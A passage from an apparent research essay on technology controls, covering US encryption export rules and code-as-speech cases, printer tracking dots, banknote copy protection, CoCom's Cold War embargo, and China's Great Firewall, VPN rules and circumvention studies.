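Under the 2000 rules, companies could export widely sold retail encryption products of any strength after a single government review, which was supposed to take no more than 30 days. Programmers who put source code on the internet for free had only to notify the Commerce Department. The government still restricted sales of non-retail products to foreign governments and exports of equipment for protecting national communications networks, so the NSA kept some control over the customers and equipment that mattered most to it. Diffie and Landau, who worked for the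 computer maker Sun Microsystems and wanted looser rules, called the rules a clever compromise.

They give several reasons why the government relaxed the controls. Online commerce needed encryption, and companies could not control programs that volunteers in many countries wrote together. The military wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would not be secure enough if the export rules kept its encryption weak. In 1999 a bill to end most of the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and by changing the rules itself the administration kept its power to change them again. Gore was also running for President and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Commercial complaints were a major cause of the change, as they had been in the English Parliament of 1695.

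The United States could not rely on its allies either. In 1998 it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, to limit its exemption for mass-market encryption to keys of up to 64 bits. Then reports about Echelon, an American-led interception network, convinced many Europeans that they needed strong encryption to protect their communications from the United States.

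### Whether source code is speech

The 2000 rules also helped the government avoid a final court ruling on whether source code was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, a question three lawsuits had raised. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before someone can publish. If source code was speech, the government needed a very good reason to require a licence to export it.

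Karn sued over his disk, but a federal court in Washington dismissed the case in March 1996. An appeals court sent it back the next year because the rules had changed. Karn never won a ruling that the controls were unconstitutional.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code was speech for First Amendment purposes and refused to dismiss the case. She later ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, first under the munitions rules and then under the Commerce Department rules that replaced them.

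In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision, two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion without adequate court review. It did not hold that all software is speech. That September the court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it no longer counted as precedent. The rehearing never took place, because the government asked the court to treat the case as moot after the new rules came out. Bernstein challenged the remaining rules, but a judge dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether they were constitutional.

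Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. A district court ruled against him in 1998 because it considered source code mainly functional rather than expressive. In April 2000 the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The appeals court left the export rules in place and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules. The case ended without a ruling against them.

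The Junger opinion is still precedent in the Sixth Circuit, but the stronger Bernstein opinion is not precedent anywhere. The claim that the courts ended the controls because code is speech is therefore overstated. Diffie and Landau argue that officials feared the Supreme Court would strike the controls down, so the lawsuits may still have influenced the timing of the new rules.

### How much the controls delayed encryption

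Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread but wanted to slow it down, and a National Research Council committee concluded that they had succeeded. Few of the committee's sixteen members had an obvious reason to favor the industry, and thirteen had security clearances. The committee pointed out that American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales. Foreign firms had not filled the gap that the controls left. The committee found that very few of them sold general-purpose software with encryption built in, and a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found none.

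Critics cited a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Most people were unlikely to use such products, because they were separate programs rather than features of the software people already had. Some were also poor. In the brochures and manuals of a sample of foreign products, the committee found a British one that allowed single-character keys and an Israeli one that allowed keys of length zero. It did not think equivalent American products were better on average.

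The committee recognised a serious weakness in the evidence that the controls delayed the use of encryption. Hardly anyone in the United States used it either, although Americans could legally buy it, which suggests that many people did not care about it. The comparison is imperfect because the export rules had weakened American software too, but later events support the same explanation. Apple and Google did not announce that they would encrypt phones by default until September 2014, more than fourteen years after the export rules had stopped being much of an obstacle.

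The controls probably delayed strong encryption in common software for several years in the 1990s, when developers were adding encryption to browsers and office programs. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, say the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. But in most of those years few civilians wanted cryptography, so the controls had little to stop.

The controls were least effective against the most important targets. Major powers made their own cryptography, and some foreign targets already used encryption that nobody could break in practice. The controls were more useful for keeping ordinary traffic readable, because most people use whatever comes with their software. The National Research Council concluded that export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. It recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them. It wanted companies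 to be able to export 56-bit DES easily, and thought that keeping some limits would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

### What American companies lost

Industry estimates of losses varied widely. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that found $160 million in known losses in 1993. The same year, the Business Software Alliance said that $6 billion to $9 billion of American revenue was at risk. The Computer Systems Policy Project, another industry group, estimated in 1995 that by 2000 companies could lose $3 billion to $6 billion a year in sales of cryptographic products, and ten times that in sales of the computers that went with them. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, according to Kehl and colleagues.

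Most of these figures came from groups that were lobbying against the controls, and most counted sales that companies might lose rather than sales already lost. A customer who turned down an American product might have objected to its price as well as its 40-bit key. For a product such as Lotus Notes, it was also unclear whether to count the value of the encryption or of the whole package. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum, and national security officials thought the firms' figures were considerably too high.

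Some losses are easier to trace to the controls. An American bank wanted cryptography for its branch in China, but the State Department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. In another case, Chinese nationals apparently broke into a multinational's support office in China and copied its files. Because the office belonged to a Chinese company, the export rules had made it harder to encrypt the files.

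The longer-term fear was that foreign software companies would take over the market. Lewis writes in *H200*, an essay republished during the debate over selling Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China, that foreign firms were displacing American ones until the controls ended, and that American firms then became dominant. He gives no figures, and the Commerce Department and NSA study suggests there was little displacement in general software by 1996. If he is right about the recovery, the damage to American companies did not last long.

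### FREAK and Logjam

The export rules also left a lasting weakness in web servers. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the server first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s servers had to support weak "export" methods so that foreign browsers could connect. Many servers still accepted these methods after 2000, because nothing stopped working if administrators left them on.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could interfere with someone's connection, for instance on a public wireless network, could change the browser's request into one for export encryption. The server would answer with a 512-bit public key, and a faulty browser would accept that key despite having asked for a stronger one. Apple's Safari and the browser on many Android phones had this fault. Breaking the key took about seven hours on rented computers and cost around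 $100. Many servers used the same weak key until they were restarted, so an attacker could break it once and use it repeatedly. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

Two months later another team disclosed Logjam, which affected a different method of agreeing on a key. The flaw was in the protocol itself, so even browsers that followed it correctly were at risk. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number in their calculations. After about a week of computation on that number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute each.

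Internet scans found that when FREAK became public, about 37 per cent of secure websites with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export keys, as did about 26 per cent of all secure web servers. Logjam affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites and 3.4 per cent of the sites that browsers trusted. These shares overstate the immediate danger, because an attacker also had to get between the user and the server, and FREAK required a faulty browser. There is little public evidence that anyone used either flaw against real victims.

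Most of the people at risk in 2015 had never used export versions of software. Their browsers supported strong encryption, but attackers could still force them to use encryption within the limits that the American government had set in 1992. Browser makers fixed the problem by refusing the short keys, and many administrators switched off the export methods.

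## Controlling manufacture compared with controlling machines already owned

American encryption rules strongly constrained companies such as Microsoft but had almost no effect on people who copied free programs. Controls on machines show the same contrast, because a rule on makers has to reach only a handful of firms, while a rule on owners has to reach everyone who has the machine. Romania's police had to deal with every home and office that declared a typewriter, and an owner could evade the rule by not declaring one. If a government can agree on a machine's design with the firms that build it, the control does not require owners to do anything.

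There are usually few manufacturers to control, even when many brands are on sale. In 2004 the European digital rights network EDRi pointed out in *Secret code added to most colour prints* that laser printers were sold under many brand names, but a handful of companies, such as Toshiba, Canon and Ricoh, made the engines inside them.

### How quickly new machines replace old ones

A rule on makers does nothing about the machines people already own. Suppose the number of machines in use stays the same, each lasts *L* years, and owners replace them at a steady rate. Owners then replace 1/*L* of the machines each year, so a rule on new machines covers a share *t*/*L* after *t* years, and all of them after *L* years. If printers last five years and typewriters last thirty, the rule covers 60 per cent of printers after three years but only 10 per cent of typewriters, and it takes fifteen years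 to cover half the typewriters.

The formula is a simplification. If machines break down at random instead of all wearing out at the same age, the share is 1 − e^(−*t*/*L*), which gives 45 per cent for the printers after three years and 63 per cent after five. Growing sales raise the share. If sales of five-year printers rise steadily by 20 per cent a year, about 70 per cent of the printers in use after three years are new.

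These shares describe ordinary owners, who replace a machine when it wears out. Someone who wants an uncontrolled machine can repair an old one or buy one second-hand, so the last uncontrolled machines will tend to end up with the people the government was worried about. Buyers can also stock up if they hear about the rule in advance.

A government can avoid most of this problem by acting before many people own the machine. Xerox began marking the output of its colour copiers around the mid-1980s, when they were expensive office equipment. By the time colour laser printers were cheap enough for homes, many makers had been marking pages for years.

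### Yellow dots on printed pages

Many colour laser printers and copiers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page that can identify the machine. The dots were meant to catch people who used the machines to forge money.

Accounts differ on who started the marking. Peter Crean, a researcher at Xerox, said in a 2004 news story carried by IT World Canada that his company had developed the first system itself because several countries were worried about letting it sell the machines there. An early research paper from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says that manufacturers developed the marks at the request of the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on papers from the Federal Reserve and the European Union, describes a "voluntary arrangement" that the Japanese makers' association proposed to a group of central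 banks and that seems to have begun in 1993. These accounts may describe different stages. In each, the makers had a commercial reason to cooperate, since governments might otherwise have restricted sales of colour copiers.

The best-understood pattern comes from Xerox's DocuColor machines. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes it as a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows that repeats across the page. In most columns, seven of the positions stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the column's value is the sum of the positions that have dots. Dots at 32, 8, 2 and 1, for example, make 43. Three or four columns give the printer's serial number, two digits to a column, and others give the date and time of printing.

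The top row and left-hand column help catch reading errors. The printer adds a dot in them wherever a column or row would otherwise have an even number of dots. The column for 43 has four dots, so it gets a fifth at the top. If a reader misses a dot, one column and one row will have an even number, and the missing dot is where they cross.

EFF cracked this code in 2005. Supporters sent in test pages, and its researchers and volunteers compared the arrangements of dots. They also printed the same page repeatedly on one printer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. The right-hand part of the grid, which holds the serial number, stayed the same, while other parts changed slightly each time, as a date and time would. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) describes a study of 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers.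 The researchers found four pattern formats and released a program that can read the dots and disguise them.

### What investigators did with the dots

Investigators trace a copied page to the copier's manufacturer and then to the customer. The Secret Service told a reporter in 2004 that it reads the brand and serial number from a suspected forgery and contacts the company. Some companies, including Xerox, had a customer database and shared the information. Police elsewhere used a program called BITMAP, which ran on an ordinary computer with a scanner and identified the copier's manufacturer. The manufacturer then identified the particular copier free of charge. By 1998 about 23 countries were receiving the program on floppy disks.

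A correctly read serial number identifies a single printer, so it is much more precise than matching a typewriter by its worn letters, which can look alike on several machines. The investigator still has to find out who was using the printer, and the customer database may lead only to the first owner if the printer has since changed hands.

Police have released little about the results. A Dutch police spokesman said in 2004 that the method had "proven to be successful", but gave no details. Anonymous sources told a Dutch magazine that the railway police were investigating a gang that might be forging tickets on a large scale.

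The best-known case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a secret NSA report whose pages carried dots showing which printer had produced them and when. The FBI arrested Reality Winner, a contractor, for the leak. According to Sophos News (2018), her arrest affidavit said that an internal audit had identified her, and the dots may have been one of many clues.

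Police extended the use of printer tracking dots beyond counterfeit money. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that by 2007 Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros, and that its instructors supported training for Russian police. The Secret Service said it used the information only in criminal cases, but in 2005 EFF pointed out in *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* that no law prevented other uses. An EFF lawyer compared the people at risk to samizdat writers.

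It is hard to tell how much counterfeiting the dots prevented. A Secret Service spokesman quoted in *Privacy worries?* said in 2005 that copiers and printers had produced 1 per cent of counterfeit currency ten years earlier and produced 56 per cent by then. That share could have risen even if the total had fallen, and it doesn't separate laser printers from inkjets, which as far as EFF knew did not carry such codes. But people evidently still forged money with office equipment despite the dots.

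### Why few owners noticed

Yellow on white paper has so little contrast that people usually can't see the dots without a magnifying glass or a blue light, which makes them look black. Crean said that the dots covered less than a thousandth of the page. Manufacturers did not have to tell customers about them. The dots did not slow the printer or noticeably change the page, so owners had no reason to complain or to look for them. Owners who found out could do little, because the chip that added the dots was deep inside the machine, near the laser, and trying to disable it would probably break the printer.

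Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to check which machines printed dots. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* found none on test pages from Samsung or Oki machines, but warned that a printer without visible dots might use some other mark. EFF stopped updating the list, and in 2017 advised people to assume that all recent colour laser printers print some kind of tracking code.

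The main harm to lawful users is a loss of privacy. Romanian typewriter owners at least knew that the police had a sample of their machine's type. Someone who prints an anonymous complaint on a colour laser printer may not know that the page identifies the printer and the time of printing, to the minute.

### Copiers that refuse banknotes

Another control built into copiers at the factory prevents copying instead of tracing the copies. Many banknotes carry a pattern of five small circles, each about a millimetre across, usually in yellow, green or orange. Kuhn (2002) explained in *The EURion Constellation* that colour copiers check for this pattern in the blue colour channel, where the circles show up clearly, and do not copy the page if they detect it.

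Central banks could use this method because they print the notes and can add a mark that copiers detect. The Soviet authorities could not do the same with leaflets, because the people who wrote them had no reason to add such a mark. It is also much easier to build a copier that recognises one official object than one that recognises criticism of the government.

The method needs new notes as well as new copiers. American $100 bills have had the circles only since the 2009 series, so a modern copier could not recognise older bills by them. If 60 per cent of copiers had the detector and half the notes had the circles, the control would work for only 30 per cent of combinations, and a forger could avoid it by choosing a copier without the detector or a note without the circles.

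When scanners and home printers became common, central banks had to extend the control to software. Murdoch (2006), in *Software detection of banknote images*, reports that small-scale counterfeiting had increased as home equipment improved. In earlier tests, described in *Software Detection of Currency*, he found apparently identical detection code in two image editors, Adobe Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro. The company Digimarc had written the code for the central banks. Both publishers said that including it was optional and that they could not see its source code. Free software is a gap in this arrangement because its developers have no reason to include secret code and its users could remove it.

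### CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc

Central banks wanted everyone to have the same modified machine, whereas the Western allies in the Cold War tried to keep certain machines from the Soviet bloc altogether, so they had to control where each one went after it left the factory. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris and negotiated lists of forbidden technology. The lists covered computers, software, telecommunications, machine tools and other goods with both civilian and military uses. By 1989 CoCom had 17 members, including the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists on its own firms. It disbanded in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

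In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from it. They argue against relying too much on today's American controls on China and choose their evidence with that in mind, but most of the episodes are not in dispute.

Their first finding is that control lists grow. Almost any advanced technology can help an army, and politicians who leave something off a list risk blame if it turns up in an enemy's weapons. Trucks from a Soviet plant with Western equipment carried troops into Afghanistan in 1979, and the United States then pressed its allies to restrict even ordinary personal computers. American officials had also begun to control the knowledge needed to make products. Those controls were much harder to limit to military uses than controls on the products themselves.

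The lists did not grow steadily, however. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the early lists even included typewriters. Lind and Mastanduno themselves say that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo. Lists can therefore shrink, although a crisis tends to make them grow again.

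The second finding is that controlled goods still get through. By the early 1980s the KGB had about a thousand agents worldwide trying to get foreign technology, and they bribed customs officials and set up dummy companies. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that the intelligence services had obtained about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands, by open or secret means. Governments also allowed some sales. During the 1970s CoCom's members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. One exception let an American company sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them guide their missiles.

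The most notorious leak involved Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm. In the early 1980s they supplied computer-controlled milling equipment that ended up in a Leningrad shipyard, which used it to make quieter submarine propellers. Norway's trade ministry listed the Norwegian part of the order as spares for a civilian plant, and Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not cover. The suppliers updated the software at the Soviet site until 1984. American analysts discovered the propellers in 1987, and the United States punished Kongsberg and banned imports of Toshiba products.

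Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviets down, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French government later defended those sales by saying the equipment was only slightly above CoCom's limits. This suggests that Toshiba's machines were not the only possible source of the improvement. One country's leniency also weakened the other countries' controls, since a Japanese firm that obeyed the rules would have lost the order to a French one.

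The third finding is that allies quarrel. In 1981, after Poland declared martial law, the United States imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and extended them to European companies supplying a Soviet pipeline. European governments told their firms to honour the contracts anyway. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of President Reagan, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The allies quarrelled even though trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of the members' total trade.

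### Whether CoCom worked

Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom "for all intents and purposes" worked. They credit it with reinforcing the American lead in computing, because the embargo was already in place when transistors transformed telecommunications in the 1950s. But much of their article describes enforcement failures, and they later call the results mixed. They disagree with Lind and Mastanduno less about what happened than about what counts as success. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades, so CoCom failed if it was meant to prevent that, but the case for its success is stronger if the aim was to keep the Soviets some years behind.

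The usual estimate of that delay comes from Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort. In 1978 he said the controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. The controls were only one cause of that lead, so their contribution was presumably smaller. Mountain also had an interest in showing that his office was useful.

Another Pentagon estimate is hard to reconcile with his. The Pentagon put the American lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and 4 to 6 years a decade later, and blamed Soviet acquisitions for the fall. The two estimates may differ because microelectronics is only part of electronics. Officials who wanted tighter enforcement also had reason to make the loss look large. The economist Philip Hanson, who had less at stake, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint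 on Soviet military technology.

Soviet industry made poor use of the technology it did get, which is a problem for both views. Introducing a new process could make factory managers miss their production quotas. Galeev and Sastry report that a truck plant, military factories, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee bid against one another for the same IBM computer. Soviet designers also spent years copying Western chips that were obsolete by the time Soviet factories could make them. If a new generation appears every three years and copying one takes six, the copier stays two generations behind however many samples it steals.

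The Soviet Union would therefore probably have lagged without CoCom. The chemical industry, which received a large amount of Western equipment, gives some idea of what might have happened. Hanson found that the imports left the industry dependent on further imports, and that some managers wanted instructions specifying how many times to turn a valve and with which hands.

The embargo could still have mattered, because an industry that can't copy a machine has to keep buying new ones, along with spare parts and technical help, and an embargo makes all of these harder to get. Smugglers might deliver one computer for engineers to take apart, but equipping a whole industry that way would be much harder. Soviet difficulty in absorbing foreign technology may therefore have made CoCom more effective than it would have been against a country that learned quickly. Nobody can separate the effects of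 the embargo from those of poor absorption with much confidence, because the Soviet economy was never free of either. CoCom probably gained the West some time, perhaps a few years in some fields, but the evidence does not support crediting it with the whole technology gap.

### When a chokepoint holds

The printer dots have lasted for decades under a voluntary arrangement, while CoCom's members kept quarrelling and breaking its rules. Four conditions help explain the difference.

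Controls on manufacture depend on there being few makers, which is also what draws governments to AI chips. Suppose each maker independently has a 5 per cent chance of supplying a forbidden customer. The chance that none does is 86 per cent with three makers, 60 per cent with ten and 8 per cent with fifty. Toshiba's reaction to the French sales suggests that the real odds are worse, because one firm's cheating encourages others to cheat. A single supplier can defeat an embargo, whereas a few unmarked printer models do less harm as long as forgers don't know which ones they are.

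Controlling manufacture also requires the makers' governments to agree and keep agreeing. For copiers this is fairly easy, because every government wants to protect its currency and none gains much from selling untraceable machines to forgers. Agreement was harder in CoCom, because each member could profit by selling what the others refused to sell, and the allies differed over how dangerous the trade was.

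For a control on manufacture to work, substitutes have to be hard to find or make. Customers ignored the Clipper chip because they could buy telephones without it, and people in North Korea can alter a radio with a fixed dial. Forgers could switch from laser printers to inkjets. But most people who want a colour laser printer can't build one, and they have no reason to look for a model that doesn't print tracking marks if they don't know about the marks.

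A control on manufacture reaches the machines in use only as they are replaced, so it takes full effect sooner when machines have short lives. Suppose other suppliers need ten years to develop a good substitute. If the controlled machine lasts five years, the control covers every machine in use from the fifth year until the substitute arrives. If the machine lasts thirty years, the control covers only a third of the machines in use by then. An embargo also works faster on machines that wear out or become obsolete quickly, because the target soon needs replacements.

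The control itself can weaken these conditions. Lind and Mastanduno argue that chokepoints work best in the short term, before the target adapts and the coalition starts to break up. Their example is the satellite industry, where American rules on products containing American parts encouraged foreign firms to design satellites without those parts. American companies' share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. Foreign competitors might have gained ground anyway, but the rules gave their customers a reason to prefer satellites with no American parts.

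## China's internet filtering and VPN rules

China's government can control internet traffic at its border without the agreement of allies. Nearly all of the country's traffic with the outside world crosses the border on the lines of a few state-owned telecoms companies, where filtering equipment known as the Great Firewall inspects it. Like Soviet jamming, the Firewall blocks what people receive without taking away their machines, but it can block a single website, whereas jammers had to drown out a whole frequency. Most people don't get round the Firewall, although doing so costs only a few dollars a month.

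### What happens to a request for a blocked page

To open a website, a computer first looks up the site's numerical address by sending the site's name to a directory server. *Measuring the Accessibility of Domain Name Encryption* (2022) explains that these look-ups were originally unencrypted, and any equipment along the route can read an unencrypted look-up. When the Firewall finds a forbidden name in a look-up, it sends back a forged answer with a wrong address. The real answer may still arrive, but by then the computer has usually accepted the false one, and the page fails to load.

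Researchers can observe the Firewall's forged answers from abroad, because it also answers domain-name look-ups that enter China. *ProtoScan* (2025) sent look-ups for 1,400 names to internet addresses in 186 countries, and counted only addresses that had not responded to harmless test queries. Of the Chinese addresses counted, 87.2 per cent still seemed to answer for at least one name. Since the machines at those addresses were not answering look-ups themselves, the replies must have come from equipment along the route. Only China and Iran appeared to forge answers to look-ups both entering and leaving the country.

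Even if a user has a website's correct IP address, the Firewall may block that address. This is simple to do, but many websites can share one address, so blocking one site may also block unrelated ones (*FilteredWeb*, 2017).

The Firewall also checks connections for the names of banned websites. When a browser contacts a secure website, its opening message usually includes the site's name in plain text, although the page that follows is encrypted. If the name is banned, the Firewall sends each computer a forged "reset" message that appears to come from the other, and both close the connection. Further attempts to connect fail for about three minutes.

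The Firewall can't read the site names inside a VPN's encrypted tunnel, so it tries to detect the tunnel itself. It looks for traffic patterns that ordinary connections lack, and it sends messages to suspicious servers to see whether they respond like circumvention tools.

Blocking connections based on traffic patterns alone would disrupt a lot of lawful traffic. If one connection in 1,000 is a forbidden tunnel, a test that catches 95 per cent of tunnels but wrongly flags 1 per cent of other connections would block about ten lawful connections for every tunnel. Checking the server before blocking it reduces these mistakes, which matter to a government that wants foreign trade.

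### Henan's second firewall

For years researchers found much the same filtering everywhere in China. In August 2023, people in Henan, one of the most populous provinces, began to report that they could not open websites that worked elsewhere in the country. To investigate, Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025), in *A Wall Behind A Wall*, rented servers in seven Chinese cities, two American cities and Singapore. In each place one server acted as the user and another as the website. The researchers stopped their own servers from sending resets, so any reset that arrived had to come from equipment in between.

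In July 2024, researchers tested 10,000 of the world's most popular site names. The national Firewall blocked about 479 of them on connections from China to the outside world. On connections from Zhengzhou, Henan's capital, the total was 594. Connections from Zhengzhou to other Chinese cities, which never reach the national border, also failed for 122 names on average. This happened in no other city tested. The reset messages that cut off connections in Henan arrived in about 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 18 for those from the national Firewall, which suggests that the equipment sending them was inside the province.

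The researchers then tested 227 million domain names once a week between December 2023 and March 2025, with a seven-month gap. Henan blocked about 4.2 million of them at some point, and the national Firewall blocked 741,542, including 479,247 that Henan also blocked. Henan's censors were less thorough than these totals suggest, because much of the difference came from crude rules that the province kept adding and removing. On three days early in 2024, it blocked all 5,334 Australian commercial sites in one of the tests. Half of the popular sites that Henan ever blocked stayed blocked for no more than 21 days, whereas more than half of those on the national list were blocked on all 256 days of measurement.

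The national list covered about 0.3 per cent of the 227 million domain names but nearly 5 per cent of the 10,000 most popular ones. News and pornography were the largest categories. Henan blocked more business sites. Wu and colleagues suspect a connection with the province's banking scandal and the protests that followed in 2022, but they have no direct evidence of Henan's motive.

They found no provincial filter in the other six cities. This does not rule out filters there, because they used only servers in commercial data centres and tested only one kind of blocking. In September 2025 someone leaked more than 500 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, a firewall contractor, and a related state laboratory. According to Wu, in *Geedge & MESA Leak*, the files show that the company worked for governments in places including Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian. The earlier test had found no provincial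 filter in Nanjing, Jiangsu's capital. The Jiangsu system may have come later, or it may do something the test could not detect. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* lists VPN blocking and live monitoring among the functions of the provincial systems. An engineer in Hebei told Radio Free Asia (2025) that his province, Tibet and Xinjiang had been running filters like Henan's for at least four years, though this is one person's account.

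The Henan study also found that the national Firewall blocked 68 of the 10,000 names, including Google's main site, only when the connection started inside China. Earlier studies that tested from abroad, which is safer and cheaper, therefore undercounted the sites people in China can't reach.

### Licensed lines and unlicensed VPNs

China regulates who may carry traffic across its border rather than banning VPN technology. In 1996 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules requiring international connections to use channels provided by the state telecoms network. Companies can lease international lines from the state carriers, for example to connect a Shanghai office to a foreign headquarters. The 1996 rules did not mention VPNs, and for two decades the authorities seldom used them against ordinary users. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) states that no Chinese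 law explicitly regulated VPN use when its experiment began in 2015.

In January 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began a campaign against unlicensed services that was to run until March 2018. The ministry barred companies from providing cross-border VPN connections without its approval. Carriers had to keep records of customers who leased international lines and tell them that the lines were only for internal office use. Foreign firms could therefore keep their connections, but only by leasing them from a state-owned company that recorded them as customers.

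In July 2017 Apple removed unlicensed VPN apps from its Chinese app store, and it later told two American senators that it had removed 674 that year. This control on distribution worked quickly because most iPhone owners can install apps only from Apple's store.

Courts have punished VPN sellers most heavily. In 2017 a court in Guangdong sentenced Deng Jiewei, who sold VPN software through a small website, to nine months in prison. That December a court in Guangxi sentenced another seller, Wu Xiangyang, to five and a half years and fined him 500,000 yuan. Users have usually faced smaller penalties under the 1996 rules. In 2018 police in Guangdong fined a man 1,000 yuan for using a circumvention app. But in 2023 police in Chengde confiscated more than a million yuan that a programmer had earned by working for a foreign company through an unauthorised connection. Such cases attract attention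 because they are unusual, so they are poor evidence of a typical user's risk. They suggest that the state concentrates on suppliers and punishes an occasional user as a warning to others.

The campaign did not eliminate the suppliers. In *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 3,431 active "airports", the users' name for small underground subscription services that get round the Firewall. Between October 2024 and January 2025, they also surveyed 1,667 people who regularly get round it. Over half used airports, and those who used nothing else paid a median of $2.80 a month. The respondents came from online communities devoted to circumvention, so the survey can't show how common circumvention is among the public, and less informed buyers may pay more.

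Sellers of the software are far harder to control than makers of colour copiers, because thousands of people can set up a service to replace one that the police close. But the sellers operate inside China and take payment through Chinese apps that the government monitors, and the government often takes their services down. Many sellers also censor their customers' traffic themselves, presumably to avoid trouble. Of 15 services that Habib and colleagues tested, 12 blocked sites connected with Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, and nine blocked foreign news outlets.

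### Students with free access

Chen and Yang tested the effect of giving students a free tool for getting round the Firewall. In November 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, one of them among the country's best. They set aside 331 who already used circumvention tools. About two-thirds of the other 1,476, chosen at random, received 18 months' free use of a fast, reliable tool that took less than a minute to set up. The researchers also encouraged some students in both groups to read foreign news during the first four months. They could see which foreign sites students visited through the tool, but not what students without it did online.

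Only 55 per cent of the students given the tool without encouragement activated it. Students were willing to take up a free offer, since 86 per cent of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service at the same time activated it within a week. Active users of the circumvention tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly for purposes other than news, and fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news sites.

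The encouragement began with two months of newsletters explaining that foreign news sites existed and often reported events differently. The newsletters had little effect on the students' reading. For the next two months the researchers paid $2.50 for each correct answer on four quizzes based on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students who had activated the tool began to spend about 5.6 minutes a week on the site, and much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. Encouraged students spent more than twice their usual time there in the week the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, became news.

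At the end, about 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew their access. They had also learned more about censored events, come to trust the government less, and lowered their expectations for economic growth. In a ranking that combined these measures, the median student moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behiors?*, a Stanford summary of the published study, reports that these students were 64 per cent more likely to plan graduate study abroad. Chen and Yang found no change in whether they planned to protest.

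Students passed on little of what they read. If one student regularly read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. If every informed student had three new people to tell and succeeded at that rate, 100 readers would inform 38 people directly and about 62 in all before the news stopped spreading, as a samizdat text did when too few readers retyped it. Students may have told friends whom the researchers did not survey, but Chen and Yang's calculations suggest that the Firewall could survive even if many more students got free access without encouragement.

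The study has other limits. Encryption hid what the students read on Google, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, so some may have seen political news there. About a quarter dropped out before the final survey, although dropouts were similar across the groups. The students were unusually privileged, and the experiment started before the 2017 campaign. Fear does not seem to have been their main obstacle. Although they knew that the tool recorded their activity, 77 per cent of the men used it to visit pornographic sites at least once. When a survey method hid individual answers, 69.7 per cent said they did not completely trust the central government, compared with 68.9 per cent when asked directly.

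### The sudden block on Instagram

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, apparently to stop pictures of the protests from reaching the mainland. To study what users did next, Roberts and Hobbs collected 419,279 Instagram posts from that September and October that were tagged with a location in mainland China.

In Roberts and Hobbs's sample, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The block therefore drove away almost half of Instagram's active users, and the remaining 53 per cent could post only by getting round the Firewall. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. Roberts and Hobbs roughly estimate that between 8 and 16 million people continued to use Instagram, but this depends on guesses about how many had used it before and how often people tag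 their location, so the percentages are more reliable.

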